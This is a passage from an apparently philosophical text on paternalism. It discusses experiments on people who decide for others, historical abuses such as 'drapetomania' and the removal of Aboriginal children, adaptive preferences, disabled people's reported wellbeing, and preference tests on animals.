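Architects do not seem to project their own values onto choosers only because they lack information. An architect who knows nothing about choosers except that they are people like her could sensibly rely on her own taste, since it is the only evidence she has. The least patient architects did expect choosers to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient architects expected. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how similar other people's choices are to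 our own. But when Ambuehl and colleagues told architects how other people had actually chosen, neither the false consensus nor the projection of ideals became weaker. An architect who was using her own taste only to make up for missing data would have stopped once she had the data.

The false belief also made patient architects stricter than they realised. They constrained more choosers than impatient architects did, without expecting to. Among architects who intervened, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their restrictions would affect, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the interventions were misguided even by the architects' own aims. That conclusion is fair for the patient architects, but most architects overestimated how many people they constrained. On average, they thought they were constraining 9.5% of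 choosers, but the true figure was 5.6%, because most people choose patiently without help.

The experiment shows that an architect with different tastes would have reached a different verdict about the same stranger, so an architect's verdict is weaker evidence about him than it seems to her. The architects may still have been right about what was good for the choosers, even if they were projecting their own ideals. Giving up €9 to have €4 six months sooner is a terrible bargain for almost anybody, and removing that option may have saved a few people from ticking the wrong box.

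The pattern extends to real policies. Ambuehl and colleagues asked 403 people in Germany about taxes in Switzerland, which they would not have to pay themselves. The more often people went binge drinking, the less they supported a higher Swiss tax on alcohol. Smokers supported taxing Swiss cigarettes less than non-smokers did, and slimmer people were more supportive of taxing sugary drinks. A follow-up survey in the United States allowed for the possibility that drinkers might doubt that such taxes work. The pattern was still clear for alcohol taxes and compulsory retirement saving, but not for taxes on sugary drinks or limits on short-term loans.

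### When the architect knows what the chooser would want

Ron's doctor could only estimate his informed preference. In a laboratory, experimenters can put someone in the doctor's position who doesn't need to estimate. In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) used a choice between a certain €15 and a lottery with an 80% chance of €20 and otherwise nothing. The people in the doctor's position, called architects, knew the odds and could either let the chooser decide or impose one of the options on him.

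In the first of two experiments, Grossmann varied how much the chooser could learn about the lottery by watching sample draws. Architects intervened less often when the chooser knew more. In the second, 22% of 600 architects intervened when the chooser knew nothing about the odds, and about 8% when he knew them exactly. In both experiments, full knowledge cut interventions by more than 60%. This fits Mill's example, in which an officer may seize a traveller only because the man doesn't know the bridge is unsafe.

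Mill would have been less pleased with what some architects did next. Grossmann told them about a chooser who didn't know the odds, but also told them which option he would have picked if he had. An architect who wanted to serve this man's informed preference only had to impose that option. To measure what architects actually did, Grossmann supposed that they gave each option a score:

W = φU + (1 − φ)V.

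U is 1 if the architect prefers the option and 0 if she doesn't. V is 1 if the chooser would prefer it when fully informed and 0 if not. φ is the weight the architect gives to her own preference, which on Mill's view should be 0. Grossmann estimated φ at 0.29 when architects had to guess what the chooser would want and 0.43 when they knew. Both estimates are clearly above zero, but they are too imprecise to show that knowing increased φ. Grossmann summarizes them as about a third.

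A weight of a third, or even 0.43, can still matter although the chooser's preference counts for more, because Grossmann's model also includes a good deal of random variation in what architects do. With the estimates for known preferences, an architect who agrees with the chooser imposes the option they both like about 71% of the time. An architect who disagrees imposes the option the chooser would have wanted about 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

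Interveners also favoured the safe €15 more than either party's preference can explain. When the architect and the informed chooser both preferred it, the architect imposed it in 43 of 54 cases (79.6%). When both preferred the lottery, she imposed the lottery in only 12 of 23 (52.2%). The other 11 architects imposed the €15, which neither they nor the informed chooser preferred. The numbers are small, but the behaviour is familiar. A trustee who gambles with her own savings may put her nephew's in the bank, because she would feel responsible if he lost everything. People who decide for others therefore bring ideas about what is respectable, as well as their own tastes.

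About 80% of architects told the chooser the odds when they had the chance. They were 13 percentage points less likely to tell him if they thought that not knowing the odds would make him more likely to choose the option they preferred. Grossmann estimates that about 3% kept the chooser ignorant and then decided for him, which means they had created the gap in knowledge that made their intervention look justified.

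A much larger study found the same reluctance to use force. In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 14,000 Americans for two experiments. Each participant learned that a worker was about to pass up a guaranteed $4 for an even chance of $10 or nothing. The worker had the odds wrong, and would take the $4 if he knew them. About 86% of participants who could correct his mistake did so, but only about a third of those who could take the choice away did.

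Some of the other two-thirds seem to have left the worker free in the first experiment because they thought his mistake led him to the better option, not because they respected his liberty. In the second experiment, some participants had to give the worker either $4 or the gamble. About 70% gave him the $4. The rest gave him the gamble, although they knew he wouldn't want it once he understood it, perhaps because an even chance of $10 is worth $5 on average. Bartling and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of Americans reason this way, caring only about the worker's welfare but not measuring it by his informed preference.

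Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues surveyed about 60,000 people in 58 countries for *Paternalism Across the World*. They found that people generally preferred soft to hard paternalism, though views differed strikingly between and within countries.

People gave Grossmann's choosers more freedom when the choosers were better informed, but may not do the same when choosers have had time to think. In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, Grossmann (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans, the "architects", to limit the risks another person could take. This chooser faced 25 boxes, each worth $20, but opening one of them would wipe out all his winnings. Opening 5 boxes gives a one-in-five chance of ending with nothing, and opening 12 gives nearly an even chance. Neither is a mistake if he understands the game. Most architects thought that the average chooser would open too many. When choosers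 had a day to reflect, architects expected them to take less risk but didn't loosen the limits. Architects who could also make choosers wait a day did so in addition to limiting them.

### What small payments can't show about experts

All these architects were students or members of the public who spent a few minutes deciding for a stranger. They had no training and couldn't ask him any questions. A doctor works under rules about consent, beside colleagues who may challenge her, and with patients who come back and complain. She may have learned to keep her own tastes out of her decisions, or to trust her judgement too much. The experiments don't show which, and Ambuehl and colleagues leave doctors and policy makers to future research. They cite evidence that financial advisers steer clients towards the investments they choose for themselves. The advisers may be projecting their own values,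 or they may just have mistaken beliefs about which investments do well, which affect both their own choices and their advice.

Most of the payment tasks also leave out the experts' main advantage, which is specialist knowledge. The architect knows only some amounts and odds that the experimenter could tell the chooser in a sentence. The tasks are therefore a poor test of whether a surgeon knows more than a singer about throat cancer, but a better test of how she makes judgements that medicine can't settle, such as how much his voice should count against five years of life. She may use her own values there without noticing. Knowing the patient well doesn't reliably prevent this, as the tests of relatives' predictions showed.

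In one way the experiments make real paternalists look better than they are, because the architects had nothing to gain. People who have claimed to know what was good for others have often profited from it. Bartling and Srinivasan, in *Paternalistic interventions*, also found that people in the United States intervene more when they think the other person is prone to error. That is reasonable if they are right about the person. But a whole society can regard a group as prone to error, and may then treat anything its members say in their own defence as another mistake.

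### Slaves by nature and peoples in their infancy

In the first book of the *Politics*, Aristotle argues that some people are slaves by nature because they can follow reason in others but cannot deliberate for themselves. He compares them to tame animals, which are better off under human rule because they are safer. He concludes that slavery benefits natural slaves as well as their masters, although he later says that a master rules mainly for his own sake and benefits the slave only incidentally.

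It is hard to tell who is a slave by nature. Aristotle admits that nature often gives slaves the bodies of free men, and that law and war enslave some people who don't deserve it. Yet he doesn't count a man's fighting for his freedom as evidence that he can run his own life, though one might expect him to. He likens war to hunting, and calls it just when it is waged against "men who, though intended by nature to be governed, will not submit". He has already assumed that these men can't deliberate, so he does not treat their resistance as a judgement that deserves an answer. Submitting doesn't help their case either, since he says that the peoples of Asia are always in subjection because, though clever, they lack spirit.

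Aristotle doesn't keep to the theory that some people need a master for their own good. Near the end of the *Politics*, he recommends offering slaves their freedom as a reward for service, which would be strange if they needed a master.

In *On Liberty*, Mill excludes "barbarians" from his principle of liberty because he assumes that whole societies go through a childhood, though he rejected the idea that some peoples are inferior by nature. He thinks the principle does not apply until people can be improved "by free and equal discussion", and that until then they should obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne, if they are lucky enough to find one. Mill had a professional interest in the question, because he worked for the East India Company for 35 years.

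This test is less fair than it sounds. If Indians rejected a reform that British officials recommended, the officials decided whether their own case was weak or the Indians were not yet open to persuasion. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill says that peoples whose passions are too violent, or whose pride is too touchy, to leave their quarrels to the law need a largely despotic government that they do not control. An official who accepted this could read proud resistance to his rule as a sign that people needed it. They had little chance to prove him wrong, because a despot doesn't have to discuss anything with his subjects on free and equal terms.

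Mill saw part of the difficulty. In the same book, he warns that foreigners govern badly because they "do not feel with the people" and cannot tell from their own reactions how the people they govern will react to a measure. This describes projection well. However, he did not conclude that Indians should govern themselves. He wanted trained administrators, who were also foreigners, to rule them instead of politicians in London.

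### Flight as a disease

Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, classed enslaved people's refusal to stay with their owners as a medical symptom. In his *Report on the Diseases and Physical Peculiarities of the Negro Race* (1851), he claimed to have discovered "drapetomania", a mental disease that made enslaved people run away and whose diagnostic symptom was running away. Cartwright believed that God had made black people to be submissive, and that they were content when their owners kept them in that position and looked after them like children. On this view, a well-treated person who fled must be ill.

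Cartwright also told owners how to spot the disease early. He said that people about to run away first became sulky and dissatisfied. If there was a cause, the owner should find and remove it, but Cartwright did not list wanting to be free among the causes. If they were sulky "without cause", he reported that experience favoured whipping them.

Cartwright claimed that a second disease, "dysaesthesia aethiopica", made those who stayed work carelessly, break tools and damage crops. He wrote that overseers called it "rascality" and were wrong to think it deliberate. He also claimed that nearly all free black people had the disease unless a white person was directing them. He could therefore treat both running away and working badly as signs of illness, and working well as confirmation that slavery suited the person.

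Frederick Douglass had published an account of his enslavement and escape six years earlier, so Cartwright could have read how a fugitive explained his own actions. But people who accept a diagnosis of this kind have a reason to dismiss what the diagnosed person says, even though that person knows most about the case.

Official evidence was no more reliable. The United States census of 1840 seemed to show that insanity was about ten times as common among black people in the free states as in the slave states. Edward Jarvis, a physician in Massachusetts, checked the returns and found towns that reported insane black residents but had no black residents at all. In Worcester, the census had counted the white patients of the state asylum as black. John Calhoun, the Secretary of State, nevertheless used the figures in 1844 to argue that freedom harmed the people it was supposed to help. When Congress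 asked about the errors, he gave the investigation to the man who had run the census, who stood by his results.

### The removal of Aboriginal children

Within living memory, Australian governments used the argument to justify taking Indigenous children from their families. *Bringing Them Home* (1997), the report of a national inquiry by the Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission, estimates that the authorities forcibly removed between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children between about 1910 and 1970. The inquiry took evidence from 535 Indigenous people, many of whom had been removed as children.

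The laws commonly referred to the child's welfare. In New South Wales, officials at first had to convince a court that a child was neglected. A 1915 amendment let the Aborigines Protection Board take any Aboriginal child without a hearing if it thought this was in the interest of the child's moral or physical welfare. Parents who objected had to go to court themselves. When general child welfare laws later replaced these powers, officials again had to show neglect. But the inquiry found that they judged neglect by non-Indigenous standards and often mistook poverty for it.

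Parents resisted however they could. One witness from Western Australia remembered adults rubbing the children with charcoal and animal fat each morning so the police would not pick out the lighter-skinned ones. The inquiry quotes James Isdell, a protector of Aborigines in the same state, who wrote in 1909 that he would take such a child from its mother "no matter how frantic her momentary grief might be". He added that these mothers soon forgot their children. Isdell could see the grief, but because he assumed it would not last, he didn't take it as evidence that a mother was attached to her child, or that the child would lose anything by leaving her.

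The inquiry also used a 1994 national survey to compare Indigenous adults whom the authorities had removed as children with those who had grown up in their own communities. Those removed were no better educated and no more likely to have a job. They were about twice as likely to describe their health as fair or poor, and about twice as likely to have been arrested more than once in the previous five years. The two groups may have differed in other ways from the start, so the survey can't measure precisely how much harm removal did. But the survey shows no sign of the benefits that were supposed to justify removal.

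### How far the record counts against the argument

The men who made these claims reasoned badly about other people, but not always illogically. Suppose an official offers a stranger a plan and considers three possibilities before she answers. She will accept if the plan is good and she judges well. She will refuse if the plan is good but she judges badly, or if the plan is bad and she judges well. He thinks the last possibility is very unlikely, so when she refuses, he becomes more confident that she judges badly, which follows logically from his assumptions.

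| Possibility | Before she answers | After she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Good plan, good judgement | 50% | 0% |
| Good plan, bad judgement | 45% | 90% |
| Bad plan, good judgement | 5% | 10% |

Her refusal has doubled his confidence that she judges badly, and he still thinks his plan is probably fine. If he had started by giving 25% to each of the last two possibilities, the same refusal would have left him evenly divided between them. If he had given the third no chance, as Cartwright in effect did, nothing she said could make him doubt the plan.

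Doctors reason the same way about a delirious patient who pulls out his drip, and they are usually right, but they also have other evidence: he has a high fever and thinks it is 1987. Cartwright's evidence that a fugitive was ill was that he had fled, plus a theory about everyone of his race. The argument is most dangerous when the only sign of incapacity is that the person disagrees, or belongs to a group the knower already considers incapable.

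The historical record is also a biased sample. People remember these cases because they were monstrous, and no national inquiry collects evidence from adults who are glad that somebody made them learn to read. Nobody knows what share of all overrides turned out badly, and we can't estimate it from these cases. Some of them weren't even sincere mistakes. Slave owners lived off the people they claimed to be helping, and some Australian officials wanted Aboriginal people to disappear into the white population. The use of an argument as a pretext is a reason to be suspicious of people who make it, but it doesn't make the argument's premises false.

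A defender of the argument can therefore say that Aristotle, Cartwright and Isdell were wrong about the facts. They did not know what was good for the people they overrode, and did not leave them better off, so premises 2 and 3 were false and the argument never applied. This is correct, but it would not have helped at the time, because each of them believed the premises and had an explanation ready for anyone who disagreed. Corrections came mostly from critics like Jarvis and from the people whose testimony the argument had ruled out, and in Australia they came decades too late for most of the children.

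Sincerity or confidence can't show that someone who makes the argument today is different, since a sincere and confident person could have made all the same mistakes. He would do better to say in advance what the person he is deciding for could say or do to change his mind, and to let somebody else judge whether that has happened.

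## When people are content with hard lives, are they mistaken?

Anyone who thinks slavery is bad even for a slave who doesn't mind it has to deny that a slave's contentment proves slavery suits him. Cartwright, the physician who called running away a disease, would have accepted it as proof. So people who discount what others say about their own lives are not always trying to control them. Some of the best known have been philosophers and economists who worried that poor and oppressed people were asking for too little.

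### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster built a theory on this story in *Sour grapes* (1982). He calls a preference adaptive if the person formed it by adjusting to what was available. Suppose a ruler wants to satisfy as many of his subjects' wants as he can. He can keep the grapes from the fox and count it as no loss, since the fox says he doesn't want any. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he would never get them. Elster finds it hard to see how such a preference could justify keeping the grapes from him.

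Theories that appeal to informed wants, such as Railton's, handle the fable easily, because the grapes are ripe and the fox falsely believes they are sour. They have more trouble with a fox who knows the grapes are sweet but has lost his taste for them.

People who adjust to a loss are not always fooling themselves. A woman who goes deaf might decide that music was never worth much, or she might learn sign language, make deaf friends and come to love signed conversation. Either change would make her more content. But in the first case she has only lowered her aims, while in the second she has learned to value something new, and she can still think music is wonderful.

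Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately shape their wants to fit their limits, which he calls character planning. According to Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Elster thinks that foxes usually downgrade what they can't have and planners usually upgrade what they can, though these are only typical signs. Colburn himself argues that an adaptive preference has an explanation of which the person is necessarily unaware. It isn't enough that the fox's change was unconscious, since hardly anyone decides to become hungry or sleepy. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour if he realised he believed it only because they were out of reach. The deaf woman, however, can know exactly how she came to love signing and still love it just as much.

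An outsider could therefore explain to someone how their preference formed and see whether they keep it. But a preference they keep may still be bad for them. A maid may know that she stopped wanting to be a teacher because no college would have taken her, and she may have accepted that. It might still be much better for her to teach. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if preferences like hers are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive. That seems right about the maid. She is worse off because she is missing something good, and nobody can judge that without a view of what is good for her.

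### Sen's widows and Nussbaum's list

The economist Amartya Sen gave one of the best-known reasons to distrust contentment. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discusses a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were a particularly deprived group. Almost all of the difference came from the vaguer answer, "indifferent", which 45.6% of widowers and no widows gave.

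Sen thinks that people who have been deprived for a long time can't grieve about it constantly, so they take pleasure in small mercies and stop hoping for what seems impossible. A planner who assigned doctors based on complaints would therefore send them to the widowers, who complain more than the widows, even if the widows were sicker.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes something similar in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She visited women near Mahabubnagar, in southern India, who were badly undernourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they felt no anger about this, because they knew no other way of living. Afterwards they began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

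Nussbaum wants to judge such lives by a standard that doesn't depend on how satisfied people are. She proposes a list of ten capabilities, or things that everyone should be able to do and be. They include living to a normal age, being healthy, moving about safely, forming attachments, playing, and planning one's own life. On this approach, a person's preference is adaptive if she formed it because her options were limited and what she prefers is worse than what she should have.

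In both examples, outsiders had knowledge that they could check and pass on. A doctor can examine a widow, and anyone can test a well. The women near Mahabubnagar changed their minds when they learned more, so they resemble Harsanyi's Ron, who asked for the wrong drug. Their case doesn't show that someone can know all the facts, be content, and still be wrong about her own good.

Nussbaum's list allows that verdict, but she doesn't conclude that others may force people to live by the list. She wants governments to give people the capabilities and let them decide whether to use them. Someone with plenty of food, for example, may still fast. In *Disability, rationality, and justice* (2020), Jessica Begon asks when to trust people who say they are satisfied. She distinguishes a preference that is a poor guide to a person's interests from one that is a poor guide to what society owes her. A wheelchair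 user who says she is happy at home may be right about her own good, and the town may still owe her a ramp. Building it doesn't override her wishes, because she doesn't have to use it.

### What disabled people and their doctors say

Disabled people are harder to treat like Sen's widows, because many know the facts about their condition better than anyone and still say that their lives are good. For *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said that their quality of life was good or excellent, which Albrecht and Devlieger call a paradox because most outsiders seem to find such lives undesirable. But nearly half of this group did not give that answer, and the proportion varies from place to place. In *Moving toward wellbeing* (2025), a survey of physically disabled people in Saudi Arabia,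 45% were in the two highest bands for quality of life and a quarter were in the two lowest.

Locked-in syndrome is a more extreme case. Patients are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak, usually after a stroke in the brainstem, and many can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association for *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011). Patients rated their well-being from −5 (the worst period they had ever had) to +5 (the best period of their life before the illness). Of the 65 patients in the analysis, 47 (72%) rated their well-being at 0 or more, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

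Bruno and colleagues call the first group happy, but that word is too strong for anyone who gave a 0. The sample probably also overstates how happy these patients are. Seventy-seven people never replied, and the study left out 26 more who gave incomplete answers and had less education and more pain than the rest. The patients also needed a carer's help to answer, and may not have wanted to complain in front of someone they depended on. Still, even if every missing patient was miserable, the happy group would be 47 out of 168, or 28%, so a good number of people do seem to live contentedly in this condition.

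Their other answers are harder to interpret. Most patients (58%), including about half of the happy ones, would not want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped. Bruno and colleagues admit that this complicates the claim that these patients are happy. It doesn't refute the claim, because a person can enjoy her life and not want to risk further brain damage to prolong it. Only four of the 59 patients who answered a question about euthanasia wished for it.

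Patients who had been locked in for longer were more often happy. They may have adapted, or the unhappy ones may have died sooner. A study that follows the same people can help separate these explanations. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, compared the answers of 39 patients in 2007 and 2013. Nearly three-quarters reported a stable or better quality of life, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, and the severity of their handicap in 2007 made no difference. But "stable" includes people who were unhappy both times, and the study could follow only those who survived.

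Doctors take a more negative view of disability. In *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 714 American physicians, 61% of the eligible ones they approached. They found that 82.4% thought people with significant disability had a worse quality of life than other people. That figure includes doctors who answered only "a little worse". The question didn't name a disability, so one doctor may have been thinking of deafness and another of severe mental illness. Doctors who were disabled, or had a disabled relative, were as likely to give these answers as the rest.

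The doctors' answers and the patients' can both be true. If 54% of disabled people and 80% of everyone else said that their lives were good, most disabled people would be content and the doctors would still be right about the average. Richard Lucas's 2007 study of two large national surveys found that long-term disability often lowers people's satisfaction with life permanently.

Comparing both sides' answers to the same question is more telling. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, reports that 86% of people with severe paralysis of all four limbs rated their quality of life as average or better. When Gerhart and three colleagues asked emergency staff in 1994 to imagine having such an injury, only 17% expected to rate theirs that highly. Gill worked on this list with Not Dead Yet, a group that campaigns against assisted suicide and had reason to pick striking figures,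 but a gap of 69 percentage points still needs explaining.

### Three explanations of the gap

One explanation is the forecasting error that Wilson and Gilbert describe. Outsiders focus on the loss and forget that a blind person also has a job, grandchildren and a favourite radio programme. If that explains the gap, the outsiders are wrong. Doctors can also be wrong about much simpler things. Iezzoni and colleagues mention doctors who cut into the legs of patients with spinal cord injuries without an anaesthetic, because they believed that no such patient can feel pain below the injury.

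The second explanation is that disabled people have adapted. Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy patients have managed to change what they need and value, while the unhappy ones can't let go of their earlier values. If so, the doctor may be right that she would hate being paralysed, given what she cares about now, and the patient may also be right that he doesn't hate it, because his values have changed.

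The third explanation is that the two groups use the scale differently. A patient who says her life is "good" may mean "good for someone in my condition". Bruno and colleagues tried to prevent this by having patients compare their present life with their own past. But the illness can also change which period was the worst. Suppose we could measure how a patient really feels from 0 to 100. His best time before the stroke was 90, his worst was a divorce at 40, and he is now at 50. If he places himself in proportion between the two, his rating is

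−5 + 10 × (50 − 40)/(90 − 40) = −3.

Now suppose that the first weeks after the stroke were much worse than the divorce, at 10. The same feeling of 50 then gives him a rating of

−5 + 10 × (50 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0,

which is enough to count him as happy. The scale can also err in the other direction. Bruno and colleagues note that paraplegic patients may remember their past as happier than it was, and this would make their present rating too low.

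*Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* distinguishes how someone evaluates their life from how they feel from moment to moment. Asking about feelings avoids some of the problems with overall ratings. In 2005, the psychologist Jason Riis and colleagues had 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people report their moods on palm-sized computers at various times over a week. The patients were in about as good a mood as the healthy people, who had expected dialysis to make people much less happy. Lower standards for a good life can't easily explain this result, because the patients were reporting their moods rather than judging their lives. Dialysis is much less disabling than locked-in syndrome, but the result suggests that some adaptation is real and that outsiders underestimate it.

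Trusting people who have lived with a disability for years can also be a reason to doubt what someone newly disabled says about his future. A man who was paralysed last week and wants to die has no more experience of long-term paralysis than his doctor has. Bruno and colleagues recommend telling such patients that they have a good chance of being happy again, and suggesting that they wait before making a final decision, because their well-being may take up to a year to settle. Ben-Moshe's Mr. R., who wanted his ventilator disconnected within days of his accident, would be one such patient.

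### Does "adaptive" assume what it should prove?

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has given the best-known reply to people who explain away disabled people's satisfaction. She holds that physical disability is neither good nor bad in itself, but can make a particular life better or worse depending on what else is in that life. She accepts that some of its bad effects would remain even in a much fairer society. In her *Precis of The Minority Body*, she says that we are not justified in treating most disabled people's positive testimony as a sign of adaptive preferences.

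Campbell and Stramondo's review of Barnes's *The Minority Body* sets out three reasons she gives against dismissing disabled people's contentment with their lives. Suppose Anita, who has been deaf from birth, says she is happy to be deaf. To call her preference adaptive in Nussbaum's sense, a doubter has to assume that being deaf is worse for her than hearing, which she denies. Nor is it enough to point out that Anita's options are limited, because men can't become pregnant and nobody explains away their contentment with being male. Finally, Barnes thinks that people who would believe a hearing woman about her life, but not Anita, commit what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, which means giving a speaker less credit than she deserves because of prejudice against her group.

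Campbell and Stramondo largely agree, but they worry that the first reason also counts against Anita's defender. If the doubter can't assume that her preference is adaptive, perhaps the defender can't assume that it isn't. But we normally believe people about their own lives unless we have a reason not to, without asking them to prove first that they are reliable. So Anita's word should count for something until the doubter finds a reason to distrust it that doesn't already assume deafness is bad.

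How much Anita's testimony should count depends on what she says. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, thinks she is an excellent authority on whether she likes being deaf, but a weaker one on whether she would have been happier with hearing, because she has never heard anything. A hearing man who is sure he would be less happy deaf has the same problem. If Anita says that disabled people in general are no worse off, she is speaking for people who may disagree with her. Marsh quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, whose bones break very easily and who hates her disability but not her life.

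According to Marsh, Barnes also objects that the same reasoning could explain away people's contentment with being gay or female. He thinks this objection is weaker than it looks. Doubters can reply that being gay or female is not in itself bad, and that they attribute contentment to adaptation only when the condition is bad. This reply is consistent, but it requires them to decide that deafness is bad before they call Anita's preference adaptive, so calling it adaptive gives them no further evidence that deafness is bad.

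Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), looks for a way to question people's preferences without dismissing the people. She writes mainly about development workers. She thinks they should be suspicious of a preference if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and she would probably give it up after thinking about it in better conditions. They should then talk to her to find out what is going on.

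An aid worker might suppose that a woman who always eats last and least in her family thinks she deserves less food. If he asks, she may say that she would love to eat more but her in-laws would throw her out. In that case nothing is wrong with her values, and an income of her own would help her more than advice about nutrition. Or she may say that women need very little food, which is false, and they can discuss it.

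Talking does not fully solve the problem. A woman who needs the aid worker's money may tell him what he wants to hear, and they may still disagree. He also needs some idea of flourishing before he can decide which preferences to ask about. But what she says can change his mind, whereas nothing a fugitive said could have changed Cartwright's.

### Is nearly everyone mistaken?

The philosopher David Benatar extends the doubt to nearly everybody. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that even the best human lives are much worse than people think, and that it would have been better for each of us never to have existed. He says people overrate their lives because they remember good things more readily than bad ones, are too hopeful about the future, get used to misfortunes, and compare themselves with other people, which makes them overlook troubles that everyone has. He points out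 how much of the day people spend hungry, thirsty, tired, itchy, too hot, too cold or in need of a toilet, though hardly anyone mentions this when describing how their life is going.

Adaptation alone doesn't support Benatar's conclusion, because people get used to good things as well. Marsh observes that people are not clearly much happier than they were a century ago, although they live longer and are far richer and better educated. If they no longer notice these improvements, they may be underrating their lives. In his doctoral thesis, *Creating and Raising Humans*, Marsh argues that our lives may be much more valuable than we think. Benatar can answer that optimism still makes people overrate their lives overall. Marsh thinks Benatar overstates the case, though he accepts that around 80% of people are biased towards optimism, and that our lives may be notably worse than we believe, or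 at least much harder to assess.

Adapting can also improve a person's life, not just their opinion of it. If someone has stopped noticing an itch, it is unclear whether the itch is still bad for him. Benatar accepts that thinking well of your life can make it go somewhat better, but denies that this makes it as good as you think.

Even if people overrate their lives, it doesn't follow that their lives are bad. Suppose a thermometer always reads too high, by an unknown amount, and now shows 20 degrees. The room must be colder than that, but it may not be freezing. To show that lives are bad, Benatar needs a standard for how much good a life should contain. He argues that lives fall short on every major theory of welfare, and that people overlook this partly because they judge their lives by what is normal for humans. A critic can reply that a life without tiredness, frustration or death is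 a strange standard for judging an ordinary one.

Marsh argues that it is inconsistent to question disabled people's happiness on psychological grounds but not everyone else's, since everyone's mind adapts. Suppose a patient rates his life at 7 out of 10 and his doctor rates hers at 8. If adaptation has added 3 points to both ratings, the true figures are 4 and 5, and the gap is still 1. If the doctor corrects only his rating, the gap grows to 4. She may have a reason to correct his by more, since he has had more to adapt to, but she needs evidence of how much more.

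A bias towards optimism doesn't explain Benatar's own pessimism, but someone who avoids that bias can still be too gloomy. Benatar also has to decide how much an afternoon of thirst matters compared with a long friendship, and he can't learn that from studies of memory.

If Benatar is even partly right, the first premise of the argument from superior knowledge becomes stronger, because what people say about their lives is a poor guide to their good. But the second premise, which requires someone who judges better, becomes harder to defend, because doctors, planners and aid workers are as prone to rosy memories as the people they want to help. They can still know better about particular things, such as whether the water in a well is safe to drink, but they can't show that they know better about a whole life just by pointing out that the person living it has got used to it.

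## How can we tell what is good for those who cannot tell us?

A hen can't explain what is wrong with her cage, so anyone who wants to improve it has to judge for her. As the animal welfare scientist Ian Duncan recounts, Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* (1964) caused an outcry by describing hens crowded into battery cages without fresh air or sunlight. The British government then set up a committee under the zoologist Rogers Brambell to make such judgements. Its report (Technical Committee, 1965) advised against cage floors made of fine hexagonal wire and favoured a heavier rectangular mesh.

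In *The preference of domestic hens for different types of battery cage floor* (1973), Hughes and Black gave hens access to more than one kind of floor and recorded where the birds spent their time. The hens favoured the fine wire that the committee had rejected, possibly because a fine mesh supports a hen's foot at more points. The committee could not tell from inspecting the wire how it felt to a hen.

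The experiment is a good warning to experts, but it doesn't show that fine wire is good for hens. The hens could choose only among the floors on offer and may have disliked all of them. The time a hen spends on a floor also doesn't show how much she would mind losing it, or what the floor would do to her feet over a year.

### From choosing to paying

In a preference test, an experimenter lets an animal choose freely between two compartments that differ in one respect, such as the floor, and records which one it enters or how long it stays. She swaps the sides between trials, in case the animal just likes the left, and repeats the test to see whether it keeps making the same choice.

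Hens usually choose consistently. Christine Nicol (2023), in *The Gordon Memorial Lecture*, describes an experiment in which hens chose between three environments, two at a time. Different hens liked different environments, but each hen was likely to pick her favourite in at least five of six trials. A hen choosing at random would be that consistent only about 22% of the time. A hen that chose A over B, and B over C, also tended to choose A over C. Random choices would produce a consistent ranking three times out of four, so a single hen's ranking is weak evidence, but the hens as a group did significantly better than that.

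The next step is to make the animal give something up. An ordinary perch is both off the ground and easy to grip, so a hen's liking for perches doesn't show which of the two she cares about. Nicol describes a test in which Schrader and Müller offered hens low perches and high grids. The hens chose the high grids, giving up the easier grip for height.

An experimenter can also make animals work for what they get. Caged mink will push open a weighted door to reach a water bath but won't make the same effort for an empty cage or a cage full of novel objects, according to *A user's guide to animal welfare science* (Dawkins, 2005). Rats will press a bar more often to join other rats than to enter an empty cage. Marian Dawkins, an Oxford zoologist who did much to develop these methods, had argued in *From an animal's point of view* (1990) that the effort an animal will make to get something is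 an index of how it feels about it.

Suppose a rat has to press a bar 10 times for each minute of company, and earns 30 minutes a day. The requirement then doubles to 20 presses. If the rat still earns 27 minutes, it has gone from 300 presses a day to 540. Economists call such demand inelastic, and people's demand for basic food is similar. If the same rat earns 12 minutes in an empty cage at 10 presses a minute but only 3 at 20, its effort has fallen from 120 presses to 60, and it probably doesn't care much about empty cages. The comparison works best when the same animal is tested with both rewards. An old mink that gives up on a weighted door to water at a lighter weight than a young one may want the water just as badly.

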